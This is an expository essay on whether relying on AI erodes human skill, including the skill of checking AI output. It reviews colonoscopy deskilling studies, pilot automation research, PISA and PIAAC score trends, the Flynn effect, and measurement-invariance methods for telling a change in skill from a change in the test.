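During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's quality is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

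*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from about three months before doctors began using AI with those from about three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

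The study is observational and compares two periods in the same clinics, but other things changed between those periods besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

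One of the study's figures supports this suspicion. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. The difference could be chance. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if busy doctors were hurrying, both the aided and the unaided rates would drop, as they did. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' skills had declined so much that AI only partly made up for the loss. They add that randomised trials may have made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors who had already become less skilled from using it.

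The fall was also uneven. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the biggest drops, which would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, whose change could be chance. With so few doctors, a handful could account for much of the result.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, and find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. This objection seems weaker than the ones about patients and workload. A doctor whose attention slips would probably miss small, flat growths before large ones, and the study was too small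 to measure changes in advanced adenomas, which are rarer.

Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which are changes in effort. They also argue that ordinary changes over time cannot explain the drop, because the skill of such experienced doctors is unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument counts equally against deskilling. The researchers did not have data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been a useful check on effort.

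Doctors may also have shifted their attention to other parts of the procedure. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals maintain the skills doctors need when the AI fails. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

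Later work has not confirmed the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

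| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, which rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%. The Norwegian measure does not count the smallest polyps, which may be the first that an inattentive doctor misses. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

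Pedersen and colleagues, who share an author with the Polish study, point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off in the Norwegian group. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so aided and unaided work went on side by side, as in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. They were not assigned at random, and improvement from three years of ordinary experience might have hidden a loss of skill.

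Some evidence even suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

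*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Taken with the results from Norway and Japan, the Polish result looks more like the effect of a disrupted winter, or a temporary drop in effort, than a general loss of skill. A randomised trial could still show otherwise.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

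Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

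Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. Actively following the automation may therefore help pilots keep more of their skill, or sharper pilots may find it easier to stay engaged. The study tested 16 pilots at one point in time, so it could not compare them with their own earlier performance.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested the physical side of flying in more detail by asking 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted the precision of their flying better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, who make more landings. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, but the researchers compared captains and first officers in both fleets, and seniority does not seem to explain the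 result.

The two studies seem to disagree about hand-flying because they set different standards. Casner and colleagues asked whether pilots could still fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. A skill can get less precise long before it fails. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding on recent practice is also fairly hopeful, because an airline can schedule more practice but can't quickly give a pilot decades of experience. Regulators already have rules about recent practice.

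The mental skills matter more for people who oversee AI. Among other things, the pilots had trouble recognising that an instrument was wrong, which is similar to recognising that an AI system's output is wrong.

### When people kept their gains

In some jobs, people who work with AI become better at working without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-service workers whose AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved by about 15% on average. During occasional outages, workers who had used it for a while still dealt with customers faster than before they got it.

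The assistant had learned from the company's best workers, so its suggestions in effect showed everyone else how those workers wrote. Workers read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, so they saw many good examples a day and had some reason to think about them. But the outages were occasional, and speed in a chat is a limited measure of skill, because a worker who has memorised good replies to common problems will be faster but not necessarily better at spotting a bad reply.

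Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but lost the ability when it was taken away. They returned to their original skill level, so they had not been deskilled. A fall in performance when the tool is removed is therefore not in itself a sign of harm. Measuring harm requires comparing people's unaided performance with what they could do before they had the tool, or with the performance of similar people who never had it.

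The game of Go provides a longer record. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but rose after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Players also tried more new moves.

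Because the judge was a program, players who copied computer moves would score well whether or not they understood them. Memorised openings could account for some of the improvement. But Go players who study with AI have to play without it, and they find out quickly whether what they learned works. An office worker who uses AI for every report never has to work without it, so the Go result is better evidence of how well AI can teach than of what daily reliance does to unaided skill.

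Earlier technologies also give reason to doubt that tools generally make people less able. Calculators on the whole helped pupils, and Margondai and colleagues also cite a review of more than 400,000 older adults in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Cognitive decline may partly explain that result, since people whose memory is failing often stop using their devices. Habitual users of satellite navigation, however, had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

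The difference may depend on how much of the task the tool takes over. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a driver following spoken directions doesn't have to work out the route. Margondai and colleagues note that AI can take over composing an argument as well as storing facts or doing sums, so it could have larger effects than calculators did, though they treat this as a hypothesis. Early findings in this field also have a poor record. For example, a well-known 2011 claim that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up has repeatedly failed in later tests.

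### Doing the task and finding the error

Most of these studies measured how well people do a task themselves, which may change at a different rate from their ability to find errors in someone else's work.

| Study | What people did without AI | Did it test error-finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions, answered reading questions | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Sat a mathematics exam | No |
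| Shen and Tamkin | Took a quiz on a new code library | Partly, in the debugging questions |
| Budzyń and colleagues, Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues | Looked for growths in the bowel | They tested detection, but not of errors in AI work |
| Casner and colleagues | Flew a simulator with automation off | Partly, in recognising failed instruments |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Flew an approach by hand | No |
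| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Answered customers during outages | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Chose moves in Go | No |

In both studies that included error-finding, it was among the skills that came out worst. The programmers who had used AI were furthest behind on debugging, and the pilots could still handle the aircraft but had trouble recognising failures. Two small studies don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a person's ability to find errors in a task could begin to decline while she still does the task well enough. Tests of the task alone would then miss the change.

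Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian colonoscopy measure allows researchers to calculate d′, even though the doctor's search for something wrong may look like a close match for oversight. The Polish measure counts only the equivalent of hits. A laboratory confirms which growths are adenomas, and removing a harmless growth does not affect the doctor's score. If doctors became less willing to remove doubtful growths, their detection rate would fall even if they could tell adenomas from harmless tissue as well as ever. The Norwegian measure counts any polyp that the doctor judges to be large enough, so a doctor who starts overestimating sizes will appear to have improved.

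None of these studies tested how well people could find errors planted in an AI system's work before and after a period of relying on AI.

### From one session to years of use

A short randomized experiment can show that AI caused a difference. It can also compare ways of using AI, as Bastani and colleagues did, and so point to tools that do less harm. But Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

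The effects of single sessions on unaided skill must fade, level off or be offset by practice. If each 15-minute session lowered unaided skill by 0.2 SD and the losses accumulated, an average person would fall by two SDs after ten sessions and do worse than about 98% of people who had never used AI. Many people use AI every working day, and nothing like this has happened to them.

Small effects in short experiments don't show that years of use are safe, either. A programmer with two decades of practice may lose very little skill in an hour, or even in a few months. The effects on learners may also add up in a way that wouldn't be visible in a single session. A programmer who learns little about one library because AI wrote the code can catch up the following week, but if this happens with every library for five years, she may never acquire the general understanding that makes the next one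 easy to learn. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about fractions, which pupils need before they can do algebra.

The experimental conditions could bias the results in either direction. Liu's participants earned the same whatever they answered, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not need to know Trio for their jobs. People with a career at stake might make more effort to learn, or deadlines might push them to delegate even more. Shen and Tamkin also tested an older kind of tool, a chat assistant that waited for questions, and they expect greater losses with agents.

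The longest studies of unaided performance alongside AI are in colonoscopy, and their results are hard to interpret even over a few years. For the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the unaided periods before and after AI use were on average 17 months apart. Doctors at that stage would normally improve in that time. Their unaided detection rate was about the same in both periods once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, but because every doctor in the trial used AI, nobody can tell whether the later rate would have been higher without it.

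## What do long-running tests of whole populations show?

Researchers who lack a control group can compare how fast a skill changed before and after AI arrived. Nobody has kept a long-term record of oversight skill, but psychologists and governments have tested reasoning, reading, mathematics and science in whole populations for decades. A country's average score can rise or fall by 0.2 or 0.3 SD in ten years even without chatbots. Teenagers' reading had already been getting worse for about ten years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

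### The Flynn effect

Publishers of IQ tests try out each new test on a sample of the population and set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD) at 15. When a new sample takes the same test years later, its average is usually above 100. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect. In the United States, scores rose about 3 points a decade, or 0.2 SD, for most of the twentieth century. At that rate, the average person in 2000 would have scored higher than about 84% of the people who took the test in 1950.

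The effect matters in American courts because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that executing people with an intellectual disability is unconstitutional, and IQ is part of the diagnosis. Guidelines recommend subtracting 0.3 points from a score for each year since the publisher set the test's average. For a test from 2007–08, that came to about 5 points by 2024.

The rise now seems to be slowing. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) draws on two studies, one of 186 people aged 16 to 90 and one of 98 people aged 16. In each, the same people took an older and a newer test, in varying order so that practice would not favour either. Both studies showed a gain of 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 when the previous edition came out. The samples were small, and the pandemic came between the old and new norms. But everyone took the tests in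 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old at most, so AI can hardly explain a slowdown measured over ten to fifteen years.

Other countries have had larger swings. Some once gained 7 or 8 points a decade, while scores in several European countries have levelled off or fallen since the 1990s. In Norway, the rise and fall also appear when brothers are compared, which suggests that a changing mix of families is not the only cause. Reanalyses of French and German data have cast doubt on how much of the change in those countries reflected a change in ability.

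Different abilities have also changed at different rates. In 2015, Pietschnig and Voracek pooled studies of nearly 4 million people and found gains of about 4 points a decade in solving unfamiliar problems but only 2 in acquired knowledge. An average can hide opposite trends within one country. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 American teenagers in which those with IQs above 130 gained about 3.5 points a decade, while those below 70 lost 4.9.

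Any effect of AI therefore has to be measured against the earlier trend in scores rather than a flat line. If a population had been gaining 0.2 SD a decade and then stopped, after ten years its scores would be 0.2 SD below the old trend even though they had not fallen. A population already in decline could go on declining at the same rate with no contribution from AI.

### Teenagers since 2015

The most detailed recent record comes from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has used it to test 15-year-olds since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. Students take the test under supervision and without a chatbot, so it measures unaided skill.

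An SD on the PISA scale is about 100 points. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, and the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* give these changes in the average for OECD countries:

| Subject | 2015 to 2025 | In SD | 2022 to 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | −0.28 | −14 points |
| Mathematics | −22 points | −0.22 | −9 points |
| Science | −7 points | −0.07 | −3 points, which could be chance |

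The decline in reading is equivalent to about 4 IQ points, so it was faster than the rise Flynn documented in the United States. Most of the decline came after 2018. Reading scores fell by about 11 points (0.11 SD) between 2018 and 2022, or roughly 0.03 SD a year, and by 14 points (0.14 SD) between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 0.05 SD a year.

The faster fall coincides with the arrival of chatbots. If reading scores had continued to fall at their 2018–2022 rate, they would have lost about 8 points by 2025, so the extra loss is about 6 points, or 0.06 SD. Mathematics scores fell 9 points, less than the 11 expected from the same calculation. These results depend heavily on the trend's starting year. If the trend starts in 2015, the extra loss is 8 points in reading and 3 in mathematics. Chatbots may have contributed to these differences, along with other changes since 2022. The harm from chatbots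 could also be larger than these differences if something else was raising scores at the same time.

Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) reports that average reading scores peaked at 501 in 2012 and had fallen to 466 by 2025. Well over half of that 35-point decline came before ChatGPT. Mathematics scores held roughly steady until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

News reports often convert these losses into years of schooling at about 20 points a year, which makes the latest 14-point fall in reading equal to about eight months. But the OECD estimates that students gain about 12 points a year in reading in the United States and 34 in Scotland, so 14 points could be anything from five months to more than a year. Reporting the losses in standard deviations avoids having to assume a yearly gain.

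The change in reading scores varied by country. Scores fell significantly in 42 of the 74 countries and economies with results for both 2022 and 2025. They dropped by 45 points in Latvia, did not change in the United Kingdom and rose by 16 in Türkiye. The US score fell by 14 points, but Chalkbeat (2026) reports that too few schools responded fully for the OECD to rule out bias.

### What students found harder

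Between 2018 and 2022, students' reading scores fell most on questions that required them to evaluate what they had read or connect information from several places, and least on questions that only required them to find one fact. This is the most worrying result for oversight, because a reviewer who compares a report's conclusion with its tables has to evaluate and connect information.

AI is unlikely to have contributed to the loss of these skills, although the OECD's publicity for the 2025 results describes them as the ones that matter most in the age of AI. The uneven pattern had appeared by 2022, before chatbots, and the OECD found that the decline over the whole period from 2018 to 2025 was more uniform across types of question. Long texts remained a particular difficulty throughout.

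Students have also become hastier. According to Schleicher, the share of cases in which students read quickly but got the answer wrong nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. In the first and easiest part of the reading test, where students respond to simple written statements, the proportion who were fast and inaccurate rose from almost 7% to 11%. Students also left fewer questions unreached at the end of the test. More of them now seem to answer hard questions quickly, where they might once have run out of time.

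### Did students just try less?

A drop in students' effort could lower PISA scores just as a drop in skill would. The results do not affect anyone's grades, and in most countries students said they put less effort into the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Reading scores also fell most in the later sections of the test, as they would if students were giving up sooner.

The OECD looked for signs of a collapse in students' stamina in three places, including the order in which they took subjects. PISA lasts two hours and randomly assigns which subject each student takes first. Students who take reading in the second hour score, on average, more than 10 points lower than those who take it in the first. If stamina had collapsed, this gap should have grown, but it didn't. In most countries, reading scores have fallen more since 2018 among students who took reading first.

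The OECD also looked at how the position of questions within the science test affected results. A quarter of the students who took it got fixed sets of questions, each of which came at the beginning for some students and in the middle or at the end for others. In most countries, students did slightly worse on a set when it came last. The difference was largest in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand, at more than 4 percentage points. But scores had not fallen further in countries where students tired more.

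The last check used the student questionnaire, which contains contradictory statements such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily ..." A student who strongly agrees with all of them is probably not reading them. Across 23 OECD countries, the share of students who gave identical answers to the whole set was lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The most extreme form of this behaviour increased most in Latvia, which also had the largest fall in reading scores, but only from 0.9% to 2.2% of students. Even if each of the additional students had lost 200 points by not trying, the country's average would have dropped by less than 3 points.

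So neither fatigue nor careless answering explains the trend. But these checks would probably miss a student who cared slightly less throughout the test, because her scores would be lower in both hours and at every position. Passing one check is also weak evidence of passing the others. *Developing Measures of Engagement in PISA* (2022), an OECD working paper, found that most measures of disengagement in earlier rounds agreed poorly with one another.

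Two other results are harder to explain by low effort. Science scores barely moved between 2022 and 2025, although students answered the science and reading questions in the same sittings and had no more reason to try on science. The decline had also already appeared in PIRLS, an international reading test that covers mainly 9- and 10-year-olds. Many of the children who took PIRLS in 2016 were old enough for PISA in 2022, and Schleicher reports that most of the falls in PISA reading followed earlier falls in PIRLS.

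Students may still be less willing than before to work through a long text, which would hurt reading more than science. That unwillingness might be much quicker to fix than a loss of skill.

### Chatbot users and non-users

By 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. Only 14% said they never or almost never used one for any of the kinds of schoolwork in the questionnaire.

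Students who used AI for particular tasks, such as summarising a text, researching a topic or drafting an essay, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not. But according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students who used AI weekly more generally to help them learn did about as well as non-users, once the researchers allowed for family background.

The 20-point gap is as large as a typical year's progress, but it doesn't show that chatbots lowered anyone's score. PISA tests each student once, so nobody knows how the users were doing before they had AI. Students who struggle with a text have more reason to ask for a summary of it. Non-users also reported being more likely than occasional users to seek help when they needed it, and that habit might raise their scores regardless of AI use.

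Family wealth is a less likely explanation, because non-users tended to come from poorer families and still scored higher.

Scores don't fall steadily from the lightest AI users to the heaviest, as would be expected if AI did harm in proportion to use. Students who used AI for summaries and research between once a month and twice a week did better than both daily users and those who used it once or twice a year. Whether regular users score higher or lower than other students also varies by country. Students who regularly drafted their assignments with AI scored 36 points lower than others in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand.

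The size of the gap is another problem. If chatbots had lowered these students' science scores by 20 points each, and half of all students used them in this way, the average would have dropped by 10 points. It dropped by 3, so something else would have had to raise scores by about 7 points in the same three years.

Comparing countries leads to a similar conclusion. Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but the relationship accounts for only 16% of the differences between them. Changes over time are more informative than levels. Schleicher lists ten places where more than 40% of students draft assignments with AI at least once a week. The nine that also have reading scores from 2022 have all done better since then than the OECD average. Scores rose by 13 points or more in the Philippines, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, and the largest loss,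 in Macao, was 9 points. Several of these places were catching up from low scores, so this is not evidence that AI helps, but it does make chatbots unlikely to be the main reason some countries fell further than others.

One PISA finding does fit the idea that AI harms reading. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged students and by only 4 among the least advantaged, and advantaged students are more likely to use AI often. But anything else that harmed reading and became more common in better-off homes during those years could have produced the same pattern. Because each student took the test only once, PISA also can't show whether scores fell more among the advantaged students who took up chatbots than among those who did not.

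The students who took the test in 2025 were mostly born in 2009, so they were about 13 when ChatGPT came out. They had learned to read without it and had lived with it for less than three years. A cohort that has had chatbots since primary school would be a much stronger test.

### Adults

The nearest equivalent to PISA for adults is the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy and numeracy. The OECD ran the first cycle between 2011 and 2017 and the second in 2022–23, around the time of ChatGPT's release. Few people tested in the second cycle can have relied on a chatbot for long, so it is a useful baseline for measuring later changes in adults' skills.

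The baseline was already moving. According to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, 27 countries and economies took part in both cycles:

| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

A standard deviation (SD) in PIAAC is about 50 points. Over eleven years, literacy scores rose by 15 points in Finland (about 0.3 SD) and fell by 23 in Korea (nearly half an SD). Poland had the largest fall, at 31 points, but the OECD urges caution about that figure because many Polish respondents answered in unusual patterns.

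These changes are less certain than they look, because the survey changed between the cycles. About a quarter of people took the first test on paper and the rest on a laptop, while everyone took the second on a tablet. The newer literacy test also has more digital texts and puts more weight on judging whether information is accurate and relevant. That makes it closer to a test of oversight skill, but harder to compare with the older one. The OECD repeated a substantial number of questions to link the two tests and widened the margins of error to allow for the differences. It also excluded people who did not speak the survey language from the comparison, because the first cycle could not include them.

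Researchers can follow a cohort into adult life by combining PISA with PIAAC. The OECD compared students who took PISA in 2009 with samples of people born at about the same time, tested at ages 18 to 25 and again at about 30. In Germany, Norway and many other countries, literacy kept improving up to age 30. In Hungary, Korea and Lithuania, it improved at first, then fell back to about the level at age 15 or below. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested different people each time and had to convert between two scales, but it suggests that adults in some countries were losing literacy in their twenties before chatbots could have played any part.

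The next cycle could therefore help separate deskilling from failure to form skill. Deskilling would show up as unusually low scores for their age among people who were 30 in 2023, and failure to form skill would show up among the new 20-year-olds. The drawback is that the first two cycles began eleven years apart, and at that spacing the next would not come until the early 2030s.

### Can reading stand in for oversight skill?

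PISA and PIAAC test some of what an overseer needs. The OECD's definition of reading includes understanding, evaluating and reflecting on texts, which covers careful reading and part of following an argument. How often people answer hastily gives some indication of their persistence. Students at the highest levels in science can criticise a study's methods and evidence, which is close to what the statistician with the sixty-page report has to do.

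About 7% of students in OECD countries reach those levels in science, the same share as in 2015, while the share in reading has fallen by two percentage points. AI companies and safety institutes will recruit their specialists mostly from such students, so the record is more reassuring about specialists than about the public. However, even the top tenth of readers scored 13 points lower in 2025 than in 2022.

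Neither survey measures how well people know a profession or how well they resist an AI system that argues for a mistake, which are also parts of the skill. Researchers also can't calculate d′ from either survey's published scores.

PISA does ask students about their attitudes to checking, and 83% in OECD countries agree that they should check information from one source against others before accepting it. But students can agree with this without doing it, and nearly half of those students also said they would put common sense ahead of scientific evidence. About six in ten had been given schoolwork in which they had to judge the quality of AI-generated information. On average, they did no better in science than other students after the OECD adjusted for differences in background. PISA did not test whether they had become better at judging AI output, and such a test might have given a different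 result.

Two skills can be correlated across people without changing together over time. So even if reading and oversight skill had a correlation of 0.5, a fall of 0.28 SD in reading would not be enough to infer a fall of 0.14 SD in oversight skill. Students who are good at reading are usually good at science too, yet between 2022 and 2025 reading scores fell by 14 points while science scores hardly changed. Similarly, people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, but over the twentieth century scores on some parts rose twice as fast as on others.

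A fall in reading scores is a reason to test oversight skill, since finding a contradiction in a report requires careful reading. Steady scores would be much weaker evidence that oversight skill had held up, because a programmer can read as well as ever and still lose the habit of checking what an AI system has written. Neither PISA nor PIAAC would detect that loss.

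## How can a change in skill be told from a change in the test?

Suppose a government gave a test of oversight skill to 2,000 reviewers in 2027 and to 2,000 new ones in 2032, and the average score dropped. The later reviewers might be less able, or some questions might have become harder for reasons unrelated to ability, as a question about fax machines would. The total score can be the same in both cases, but the answers to individual questions often differ. Psychologists have learned how to use those answers to tell the two cases apart, mostly through debates about IQ.

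### What goes into a score

Take one task from such a test, in which reviewers look for flaws in a short trial report and can earn up to ten marks. Psychologists describe a person's mark with an equation:

score = intercept + loading × skill + error

Skill is how many SDs a reviewer is above or below the average of the 2027 group. The intercept is the mark an average reviewer can expect, and the loading is how many more marks a reviewer can expect for each additional SD of skill. Error is everything else that affects the mark, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess. With an intercept of 6 and a loading of 1.5, a reviewer one SD above average can expect 7.5 marks.

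If the average mark falls from 6 to 5.25, reviewers may have lost half an SD of skill, since 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75. But the intercept may have dropped instead, perhaps because the report uses the output of a statistics program that nobody sees any more. One task can't settle it. Several tasks can, because a loss of skill lowers the marks on each task in proportion to its loading:

| Task | Loading | Change if skill falls by 0.5 SD | Change if only task B gets harder |
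|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.25 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Total | | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The totals are the same whether skill falls or task B gets harder. But a fall in skill lowers marks most on the task that depends on it most, while making task B harder lowers marks only on task B, which depends on skill least.

Measurement invariance means that people of equal skill get equal expected scores, whichever cohort they belong to. In the equation, this requires each task's intercept and loading to be the same in 2032 as in 2027.

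### What has to stay the same

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, adding a requirement each time:

| Level | What must match between cohorts | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks reflect which skill | No amounts yet, only whether the test measures the same kind of thing |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly skill is related to other things, such as years of training |
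| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average skill |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | The spread of raw scores, and the share of people above a pass mark |

The configural level would fail if people who were good at checking figures were also good at following arguments in 2027, but the two skills had become unrelated by 2032. A single score for oversight skill would then have no clear meaning for the later group.

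*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that at the metric level, a one-unit increase in the underlying quality has the same meaning in every group. The zero point may still differ. Two thermometers with equal degrees but unknown zeros can both show that a day warmed by five degrees, but they can't show which of two cities is warmer. Researchers with metric invariance could find out whether a year of experience adds as much skill as it used to, but not whether reviewers have got better or worse, because comparing cohort averages requires the scalar level.

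The strict level matters when an organisation uses a pass mark. If answers become more erratic, more reviewers will miss a pass mark set below the average, even if the average stays the same.

To test each level, researchers fit the equation with the relevant numbers free to differ between groups, then force those numbers to be equal and see how much worse the equation fits the data. *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners* uses the common rule that the CFI, a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, may drop by no more than 0.01. In large samples, traditional significance tests reject invariance over trivial differences. With questions scored only as right or wrong, researchers often go straight from the configural level to the strict one.

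### A decline in which nobody gets worse

The average score on a test can fall even when the people taking it are no less able. Suppose a test has 20 questions, each of which 70% of people get right, so the average score is 14, and the SD is 4. Before the next round, five of the questions become harder for reasons unrelated to skill, and their pass rate falls to 50%. The average drops by 5 × 0.2, or one point, to 13. That is a quarter of an SD, or 3.75 points on an IQ scale, which is nearly as large as the ten-year fall in PISA reading scores.

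The five questions show differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal skill. Researchers detect it by matching people on their answers to other questions and comparing how the matched people do on the suspect one. People who got 10 of the 15 unaffected questions right in each round would be equally skilled, but those in the later round would do worse on the other five.

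*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compares how American and South African students answered a physics test, and grades differences in pass rates using Cohen's h. Values below 0.2 count as negligible, those from 0.2 to 0.5 as moderate, and larger ones as high. On one question, 63% of the Americans and 8% of the South Africans were right, which gives an h of 1.25. A fall from 70% to 50% gives an h of 0.41, which is moderate, and five moderate changes are enough to produce an apparent loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. However, Cohen's h compares plain pass rates, so it also picks up real differences in ability. The physics researchers ran a separate statistical test for differential item functioning.

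Small changes spread over the whole test are harder to catch. If the share of people answering correctly fell by five percentage points on all 20 questions, the average score would again drop by one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% on a single question, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each cohort. Even if they detected the fall on every question, they couldn't tell whether the test had become slightly harder or the population slightly less able, because both would produce the same results. Differential item functioning shows only that some questions have changed relative to others.

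### The French decline

IQ tests often fail these checks. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five test batteries on which scores had changed between cohorts. Three were Dutch: an intelligence test for adults (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993). The other two came from earlier Estonian and Danish studies. Invariance between cohorts did not hold. Some subtests had become easier or harder by the same amount for everyone in a cohort, whatever their ability. Part of the Flynn effect in these data was therefore not a change in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

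A fall in scores can mislead in the same way. In 2008–9, the publisher of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale gave 79 French people aged 30 to 63 both the 1999 edition and the new one. They scored lower than expected against the 1999 norms. In 2015, Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn concluded from these results that French IQ had fallen by 3.8 points in about ten years, almost exactly the loss in the 20-question example, and argued that the cause was biological. Their claim had a considerable impact on French society. Thompson (2015), in a blog post, called the sample small but probably representative.

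Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the same data and found that only the subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge had declined significantly. A second study found the same pattern, with performance on the other subtests unchanged. Gonthier and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the questions in the five subtests that had declined were significantly harder for the recent group than for people of equal ability in the original group.

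Subtests that depended more on culture had declined more, with a correlation of .95. This is based on only 14 subtests, but the correlation is so close to 1 that it leaves little for a general loss of ability to explain. A biological decline should also have reduced people's ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and there was no sign of that.

Gonthier and Grégoire followed this up in 2022 with the 1989, 1999 and 2009 French editions, in a paper summarised in RiotIQ's *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time*. They kept only the questions that were the same or nearly the same in successive editions, and found that more than half had changed in difficulty or in some other property. Most changes were small, and they went in both directions. Verbal questions tended to get harder, while two kinds of visual puzzle got easier. Together, the changes had hidden a real rise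 in scores between 1989 and 2009. The recent American slowdown was also found by comparing an older edition with a newer one, so changes in content may account for part of it.

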